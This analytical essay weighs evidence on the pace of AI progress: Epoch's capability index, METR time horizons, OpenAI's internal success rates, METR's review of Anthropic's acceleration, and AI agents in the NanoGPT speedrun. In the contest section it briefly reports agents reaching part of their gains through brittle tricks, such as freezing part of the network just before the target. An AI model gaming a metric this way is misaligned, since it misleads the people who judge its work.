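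Contamination, the leaking of test questions into a model's training data, raises scores without raising ability. If a model has memorized a fifth of the questions and can solve half of the others, it scores 60% instead of 50%. Contamination can also distort the trend, because questions spread across the web over time and newer models are more likely to have seen them. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished for this reason, as Marcus acknowledges in *The latest AI scaling graph*.

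A benchmark trend may exaggerate progress on work that is harder to test, even if the questions are kept secret. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a program can grade, and developers prefer the same kind of task for reinforcement learning. Models therefore improve fastest on the work that is easiest to test.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind the index. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

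score = σ(α(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The slope α is large if the benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because models then go quickly from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. The five scores above come from this formula with α = 4 and a capability that rises by 0.55 a year.

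The formula lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose one model scores 90% on an easy benchmark and 50% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 4. The hard benchmark is then 0.55 units more difficult. A second model, tested only on the easy benchmark, scores 50%, so it is 0.55 units less capable than the first. A third, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 90%, so it is 0.55 units more capable than the first. The third model is therefore 1.1 units more capable than the second.

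Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit ignores release dates, so it does not build in a trend over time. Even so, the capability of the best models rose along a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This equals roughly 13 points a year on the index's published scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has about 130 points and GPT-5 about 150.

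A single index number can't fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the index without adding information.

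### Estimating algorithmic progress

The index can also help separate better methods from bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues used the relation

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in a generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

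Compute grows fivefold a year, which contributes k ln 5, or 0.27 units. Better methods add 0.30, for a total of 0.57, close to the measured 0.55. This agreement isn't independent confirmation, because b, the contribution from better methods, is whatever compute doesn't explain.

The estimate of 6 is very uncertain, with a range from 1 to 50. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of 5-fold and 4-fold, but the third implies 20-fold, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Patel and Han's experiments suggest a slower pace. If their gains from data and model design multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But the experiments covered only the pretraining of small models. Reinforcement learning and longer answers also raise scores on the index. Since F leaves out the compute a model uses to answer, gains from longer answers appear in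 the formula as better methods.

### From human working times to a time horizon

The AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) starts with the statement that Claude Opus 4.5 "has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes". To calculate such a figure, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, METR counts the task as two hours long. METR then gives the AI six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape the Epoch index uses, to the successes and failures.

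Suppose a model has even odds on two-hour tasks, and each doubling of the length halves its odds.

| Task length for a person | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The model's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% figure as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. A user who needed 99% reliability would be limited to tasks of about 73 seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

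The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer, because its contractors, unlike experienced employees, don't know the code in advance.

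Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but objects to using human time as a measure of difficulty. Ho and colleagues partly answer this objection with an index that uses no human times yet predicts the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Some of this fit is to be expected, because any two quantities that rise every year will correlate.

Their conversion formula also gives a prediction for a later model. If capability had kept rising by 0.55 units a year after GPT-5, the formula would predict a horizon of about 27 hours in September 2026. Using its new tasks, METR estimated that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, had a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. The task sets differ, but the prediction was too low by a factor of only about 1.5.

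### How fast the horizon has grown

METR first reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. It enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026 and compared the trends under the old and new sets (METR, 2026). The table also includes the rate that Faisal reports from the November update.

| Tasks and period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
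| Original tasks, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Original tasks, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Enlarged set, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Original tasks, since 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Enlarged set, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| New tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Time horizons have clearly grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period, but how much faster depends partly on the tasks used to measure them. When METR enlarged its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Over two years, the growth rate since 2023 would multiply time horizons by 21 using the original set and by 48 using the enlarged one. This difference comes mostly from the choice of tasks, though METR also tested fewer models on the enlarged set.

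The estimates for individual models are less precise. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13, which equals 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the measurement was, according to Understanding AI. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to determine the limit of the model's ability. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

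### Epoch AI's test of four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: its own index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and the coding test WeirdML V2. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the earlier data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

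A straight line fit best on WeirdML V2. On the other three measures, separate lines for models with and without reasoning fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the test supports a speedup in 2024 but doesn't show whether progress will keep getting faster.

Two things may explain why WeirdML V2 was the exception. It had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect, and developers hadn't focused on training models for its tight limits. The three measures that sped up all focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. They probably share a cause, so together they are not much stronger evidence of a general acceleration than one alone.

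A company's version of an index can give different results from the public one. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, puts growth on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on the original since late 2024. OpenAI acknowledges that its models score higher on its own version.

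### When models outgrow the tasks

A month after METR released the enlarged task set, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated. METR added its last result from those tasks on May 8 and published nothing comparable until Kinniment and colleagues introduced the new tasks on November 20, so outsiders had no new time horizons for six months.

The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks METR added to test judgment. Tasks like this are harder to grade than code but closer to what a researcher does when choosing what to work on.

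METR has also tried measuring money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement, and below which the AI is the better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

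This measure has no top score, so it should saturate less easily than a fixed set of tasks. But it covers one contest so far, the human costs are rough estimates, and METR tested none of the models released since September.

### Naam's comparison with real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam draws on records of AI use by Google and OpenAI employees to argue that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates of METR's 80% horizon based on Epoch index scores are 41 and 33 times as long, or about six and nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

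OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates, made by fitting the type of curve METR uses to each pair of success rates and assuming that tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
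| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon agrees with Naam's figure and hardly grew. At that rate, it would take about a year and a half to double. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's trend. Naam's conclusion about growth therefore depends heavily on the choice of 80%.

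The 80% estimate is also much less reliable, because it lies far outside the range of the two groups. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. OpenAI tracks other task lengths too, so Naam may have had a firmer basis for the 80% figure. Even so, high success rates on real work are hard to interpret. If 15% of requests are impossible as written, an AI must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for such requests and for faulty tools.

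OpenAI's measurements are looser than METR's. According to its September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would have taken. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method in November, so success rates from before and after the change may not be comparable.

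Employees also choose which tasks to give the AI, and OpenAI warns that these choices may change as models improve. In the November data, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An employee who divided tasks equally between the two would see a success rate of 52%. If the employee then trusted the AI with more coding, raising it to 80% of the tasks, the rate would fall to 36% without any change in the model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists similar differences between broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure. Growing trust could therefore hide some of the models' improvement over time. At any one time, though, employees presumably avoid giving the AI tasks they expect it to fail, which makes its overall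 ability look better than it is.

Google published figures for only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is growing. That claim rests on OpenAI alone.

Naam has a stronger case about the size of the gap. A working week on METR's tasks is about 18 times the estimated 2.2 hours at OpenAI. METR expected some difference because someone who already knows a project may finish up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, by an estimate Naam cites. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of less than twofold, but ten is the top of the estimated range.

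Earlier critics made related points. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks seldom penalize mistakes, limit resources or involve other agents, and that the group of people it timed was too small and unrepresentative. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, uses Naam's chart to support trusting markets over benchmark trends, but adds no new measurements. METR agrees that AI does worse on messy tasks and expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. But it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. OpenAI's 50% figures fit that pattern, but its 80% figures so far do not.

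### Early warning and confirmation

Very hard benchmarks give the earliest warning, when models first begin to score on them. In the example at the start, going from 1% to 10% took as much progress as going from 50% to 90%. A few lucky answers can produce the same rise on a small test, so it's worth checking whether scores on other hard tests have risen too.

In simulations by Ho and colleagues, the Epoch index usually revealed a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but their method also raised a false alarm 38% of the time when the pace had not changed. Even if it caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only about 2.6 (1/0.38). On the historical data, the method estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold for an alarm. Developers can see such a change sooner. As Zvi points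 out, Anthropic's recent speedup is clear only when its unreleased models are included.

A 50% time horizon gives advance notice of what AI will later do more reliably. In the example with odds that halve, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, models should succeed 80% of the time on today's 50% tasks about seven months from now. OpenAI's data give reason to doubt that real work will follow this schedule. METR's results are also slow to appear. A measurement takes at least one or two weeks, and because of the long gap in 2026, the November figures mostly confirmed progress people had already seen in the models.

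Company success rates come later still, because employees must first use a model on enough real tasks. They are better for confirming that a benchmark improvement has reached actual work. If benchmark scores rise while these rates stay flat on a stable mix of tasks, a forecaster should expect smaller economic effects than they would predict from the scores alone.

Usage is also mainly a confirming indicator. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* compared 19 types of business department after the release of GPT-5.6. Departments tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster when benchmark scores for their kind of work had improved more, with a correlation of 0.34. OpenAI suggests that benchmarks may therefore help forecast usage. However, with only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

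## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Public benchmark scores and usage data mostly describe released models, while AI companies' staff use stronger ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's best internal model scored about 7 points higher on the company's capability index than Fable 5.2, its best public model. If that scale is close to Epoch AI's, where the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, the gap is about six months of progress. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, says AI companies can also run their models with far more computing power than customers can, so they get better results even from the same model.

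Companies also keep most details of their training and the speed of their research private. In the spring, Todd had to work from public data and thought it was too early to tell whether the apparent acceleration was a fluke, the effect of extra compute, or a result of AI helping with research.

Private data can change what people conclude about AI progress, as well as when they conclude it. Without data on Anthropic's unreleased models, Mythos could look like a single jump in otherwise steady progress. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR later estimated 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

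### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyze the data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures for many areas of training, and historical data on the efficiency of its methods. METR also saw headcounts, staff surveys, the amount of code each team wrote, and the company's spending on AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that METR would have found relevant.

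METR's main benchmark result was that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, so the company made about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

Other choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the factor was 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference, which are that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, part of the 1.9 could be an artefact.

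METR also drew on the interviews and other internal data for its overall estimate. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR. Most of the METR staff on the project thought this likely, but some disagreed. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure what the acceleration meant for broader work. The estimate could be too high because the index favors tasks that a program can check, or because Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low if growth has sped up again recently.

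### Why METR credits AI

A large acceleration surprised METR because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. To cause it, some input would have had to grow much faster than before, and METR concluded from Anthropic's figures that this input wasn't training compute.

Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other possible causes of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.) A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but none explains why it has lasted. If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, and the total acceleration was a factor of 1.3 to 3, AI alone would account for a factor of 1.2 (1.3^0.8) to 2.4 (3^0.8).

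This is partly an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternative explanations is. Another alternative, suggested in nostalgebraist's LessWrong thread, is that Anthropic benefited from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. But a delayed benefit should fade, so this explanation becomes less convincing the longer the faster pace continues.

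Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mostly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. METR found no evidence of a shortage of compute, data or new methods that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

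### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's roughly 100-page report, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which ones depended on the redacted evidence.

Readers can therefore see METR's conclusion and the benchmark trend, but they can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80% or the analysis of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. Even seeing the evidence might not settle the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

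The redactions probably make the public case for an acceleration look weaker than the private one. Anthropic had the most reason to hide whatever was speeding up its research, and Zvi thinks METR is implying that it saw a stronger case than it could publish. Readers can't guess which way the redactions skew the analysis of bottlenecks, the part that matters most for forecasting the next year.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on commercial grounds and said the details could also show competitors how to go faster, which would worsen the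 risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

Critics have focused on the difference between what Anthropic knew and what it told the public. Anthropic's warning threshold is two years of progress in one year, and it plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by the time it reaches that rate. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

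In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zvi wants fewer redactions and supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report.

### Surveys and automated tasks

Staff surveys give much higher estimates than METR's. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

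People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them, and can even mistake a slowdown for a speedup. In a randomized trial that METR ran in 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models than today's, so AI may well help now.

Anthropic's earlier surveys had more basic problems. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a later survey, 4 out of 18 people thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 6% to 48%. Anthropic also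 reported a median fourfold gain in output. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks for details Anthropic left out of that result, such as the wording of the question and how long people spent answering it.

The share of tasks that AI completes is more concrete, but it doesn't directly measure how much faster research gets done. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. If all research consisted of such tasks, and the completed ones took no human time, researchers would work 1/0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. If giving instructions, checking results and dealing with failures took 15% of the original time, they would work 1/0.69, or 1.45, times as fast.

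### Why much faster coding brings less progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this means for research. The estimate is Kwa's personal view, and some colleagues dispute it.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. In a standard economic model, research output is the square root of code output times the square root of other output. If a researcher now produces eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, their research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

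Progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough estimate by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labor to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, the eightfold increase in code speeds up overall progress by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

The gain is smaller if more code can't make up for a lack of other work. In the extreme case, each unit of research needs a fixed amount of both. If a researcher who spent half their time on code now codes eight times as fast, the same research takes 0.5 + 0.0625 of the original time, so output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.78, times its earlier level. The table compares the two cases.

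| Coding speed | Researcher's output, fixed amounts | Overall progress, fixed amounts | Researcher's output, standard model | Overall progress, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 8 times | 1.78 | 1.37 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1.46 | 10 | 3.55 |

With fixed amounts, even instant coding could not raise progress by a factor of more than 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Kwa points out that researchers would then have no use for more than twice as much code, so Anthropic's eightfold increase is evidence against this extreme case if the extra code is useful.

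Some of the extra code may not be useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.83 times as much code for their tasks when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code, which gives 2.1 times the output per researcher and 1.5 times the progress. Kwa also describes colleagues making tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on one another. But these calculations assume that AI helps only with code. If it also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the gain in output per researcher, before the division by 1.83, would rise from 2.83 times to 3.22 times.

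The same formula can be used to check the surveys. If employees produced 12 times as much, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), well above METR's estimate. The fourfold gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast, but when Anthropic published that survey result in April, it also said that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace. Either people overestimated their gains or labor matters less than the formula assumes.

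### AI agents in the NanoGPT contest

METR's trial of the expenditure horizon tested what AI can contribute to research without human help. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Some ideas from the contest also work on much larger models. For example, a contestant invented Muon, a method for updating parameters that was later used to train Kimi K2.

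Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) found that four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the program silently ignored a setting. None of the four contributions was a deep new idea, but neither were most recent human contributions. The records leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how much work the agents needed.

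In the July trial, METR (2026) started AI agents from the March record. The best gains, about 1.5% from Opus 4.8 and 1% from GPT-5.5, equaled only one or two human contributions. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's, leaving 0.9% and 0.5%. The rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

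The cost comparison with human labor is much less certain than the gains. Opus 4.8's horizon is $3,300, assuming that a 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor. The horizon would be $120 if that labor cost $1,000, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000.

Newer models have done better on a different version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. In August, the AI company Prime Intellect tested 18 models without internet access, starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps. The best human result at the time was 2,600. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in nearly nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human result. Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. A year earlier, agents had struggled to reproduce known records even with hints, according to *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025).

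Prime Intellect's task was easier in one important way, because its agents started far behind the human record, while METR's had to improve on a record. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The strongest models found much the same ideas as the weaker ones but tested them more carefully and returned to discarded ideas when other parts of the program changed.

The small gains in July are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The agents in the contest worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers choose the problems and use AI for help. Anthropic also had stronger models by October. But the contest makes it harder to believe that autonomous agents accounted for much of the acceleration before the summer.

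### How to weigh private evidence

Private evidence is stronger when someone outside the company has examined it. Only employees can explain their answers to a Slack poll, but METR examined the benchmark scores behind its estimate and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring the acceleration. How much the outsiders saw also matters. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, so the reviewers could judge its argument but not the underlying data.

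The outsiders must also be free to contradict the company. Suppose a reviewer has an 80% chance of reporting a doubling if it happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. If the company can't block the report, a report of a doubling favors a real one by 4 to 1. Now suppose the company invites five such reviewers and publishes only a single favorable report. It will almost certainly have one to publish if the doubling happened, but it will also have one 67% of the time if it didn't, so the published report favors a doubling by only about 1.5 to 1.

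Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that the company removed nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. In November, METR could state its conclusions freely, but the evidence was heavily redacted. The November terms protect readers better against a suppressed verdict but less well against an honest mistake by METR.

METR has some independence because it is funded by donations and does not accept payment for this work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But it depends on companies for access, which might make it reluctant to offend them. It is therefore reassuring that METR found Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration, since Anthropic is unlikely to have chosen that finding.

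Anthropic had reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. It was about to sell shares, and investors like fast progress. But a factor of 2 would bring burdensome safety commitments into force, and it would be awkward for a company whose chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. The 12-fold productivity figure fits the first motive and the cautious wording in August fits the second, so both are weaker evidence. McCandlish's agreement with METR is harder to explain by either motive, but he was judging the same data from the same company, so it adds little independent evidence.

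METR's estimate relies on three models that Anthropic had not released. Once those models are public, outsiders can check part of the estimate by running them on the same kinds of benchmarks. If the models score well below Anthropic's internal figures, the factor of 1.9 was probably too high.

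## Which indicators moved before the headlines

Anthropic's models had been improving faster for about a year before METR reported it. An indicator can only warn people if they can see it before the news covers the outcome, so it matters when figures become public as well as when they change. In the table, the lead is the time from the change to the shift in news coverage, and the usable lead counts only the part of that time after outsiders could first have known.

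| Episode | Quantity changed | Outsiders could know | Coverage changed | Lead | Usable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models raise test scores | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | February 18, 2026 | 17 months | 17 months |
| GPT-5 keeps to METR's trend | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | February 18, 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| Coding agents become reliable | November 24, 2025 | January 3, 2026 | February 18, 2026 | 12 weeks | 6½ weeks |
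| Anthropic's progress speeds up | October 2025 | September 22, 2026 | Early November 2026 | 13 months | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss falls | February 2026 | November 22, 2026 | Within days | 9 months | Almost none |

The median lead is nine months, but the median usable lead is only six and a half weeks.

### The plateau stories of 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, two months before the press reported that AI progress was stalling. The story spread quickly after Reuters ran it on November 11. A week later, The Manila Times (2024) described a "quietly growing belief in Silicon Valley" that breakthroughs might be slowing down. Sparks (2024) thought the era of explosive growth might be ending. On December 20, the day OpenAI announced o3, Advisor Perspectives (2024) carried a Bloomberg column whose writer expected progress to slow, "possibly to a crawl", and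 called the new reasoning models plainly iterative.

Journalists had the evidence but weren't sure what it meant. TIME's story about the slowdown mentioned that o1-preview beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks and fell short on others. CFG's *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* argued that o1 had opened a new way to improve models, by letting them think for longer. That was correct, but one model with mixed results was weak evidence for it. An outsider could have been much more confident after o3's ARC-AGI score in December, and would still have had a usable lead of 14 months.

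The end date for this episode is debatable. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 made headlines around the world in January 2025, and treating those headlines as the end would cut the lead to four and a half months. But much of that coverage was about cost and Chinese competition, and talk of a slowdown soon returned.

### GPT-5 and the "AI chill"

OpenAI promised "a significant leap in intelligence" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), but many users were disappointed. Advisor Perspectives had already raised concerns about a slowdown, and by October 1 Fortune (2025) had described an "AI chill" that might pass or deepen.

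According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR tested GPT-5 before its release. It estimated the model's time horizon at 138 minutes, up from 94 minutes for o3, which was released less than four months earlier. At that rate the horizon would double every 6.7 months, close to METR's usual estimate of seven. GPT-5's improvement was in line with the trend, which disappointed people who had expected a much larger one.

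The estimated ranges for GPT-5 (68 to 281 minutes) and o3 (48 to 165 minutes) overlapped, so the comparison alone couldn't rule out a standstill. The evidence against a plateau came mostly from the previous six years of progress.

### The coding agents of November 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Many programmers later said that coding agents, which write and test software on their own, became reliable at that point.

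The change barely showed in scores on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding benchmark. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog that tracked these models, gives scores of 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, so it failed about a sixth fewer tasks than Sonnet 4.5. But the programmer Max Woolf thought Opus 4.5 and its successors were an order of magnitude better than models released months earlier.

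METR's time horizon showed a bigger improvement, but not immediately. Shortly before Christmas, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) still listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the best model METR had tested, with a time horizon of 2 hours 53 minutes. By January 3, the AXRP podcast was citing 4 hours 50 minutes for Opus 4.5.

Experienced users took about as long to make up their minds. Simon Willison wrote on the day Opus 4.5 came out that new models had become difficult to evaluate, and on January 4 he called the November releases an inflection point. By February 18, a New York Times opinion piece by Paul Ford, a former software executive, had brought the news to a general audience. Woolf complained that no one could describe the improvement in public without sounding like they were hyping AI, which may be one reason such reports spread slowly.

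Another possible explanation, from Transformer, is that most people, including journalists and policymakers, didn't use coding agents, and ordinary ChatGPT users no longer noticed improvements because older models already answered their questions well enough.

METR's chart then became news itself. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) appeared on February 25, five days after METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to it. The chart looks less impressive as a predictor of headlines because it helped cause them.

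### Figures published too late

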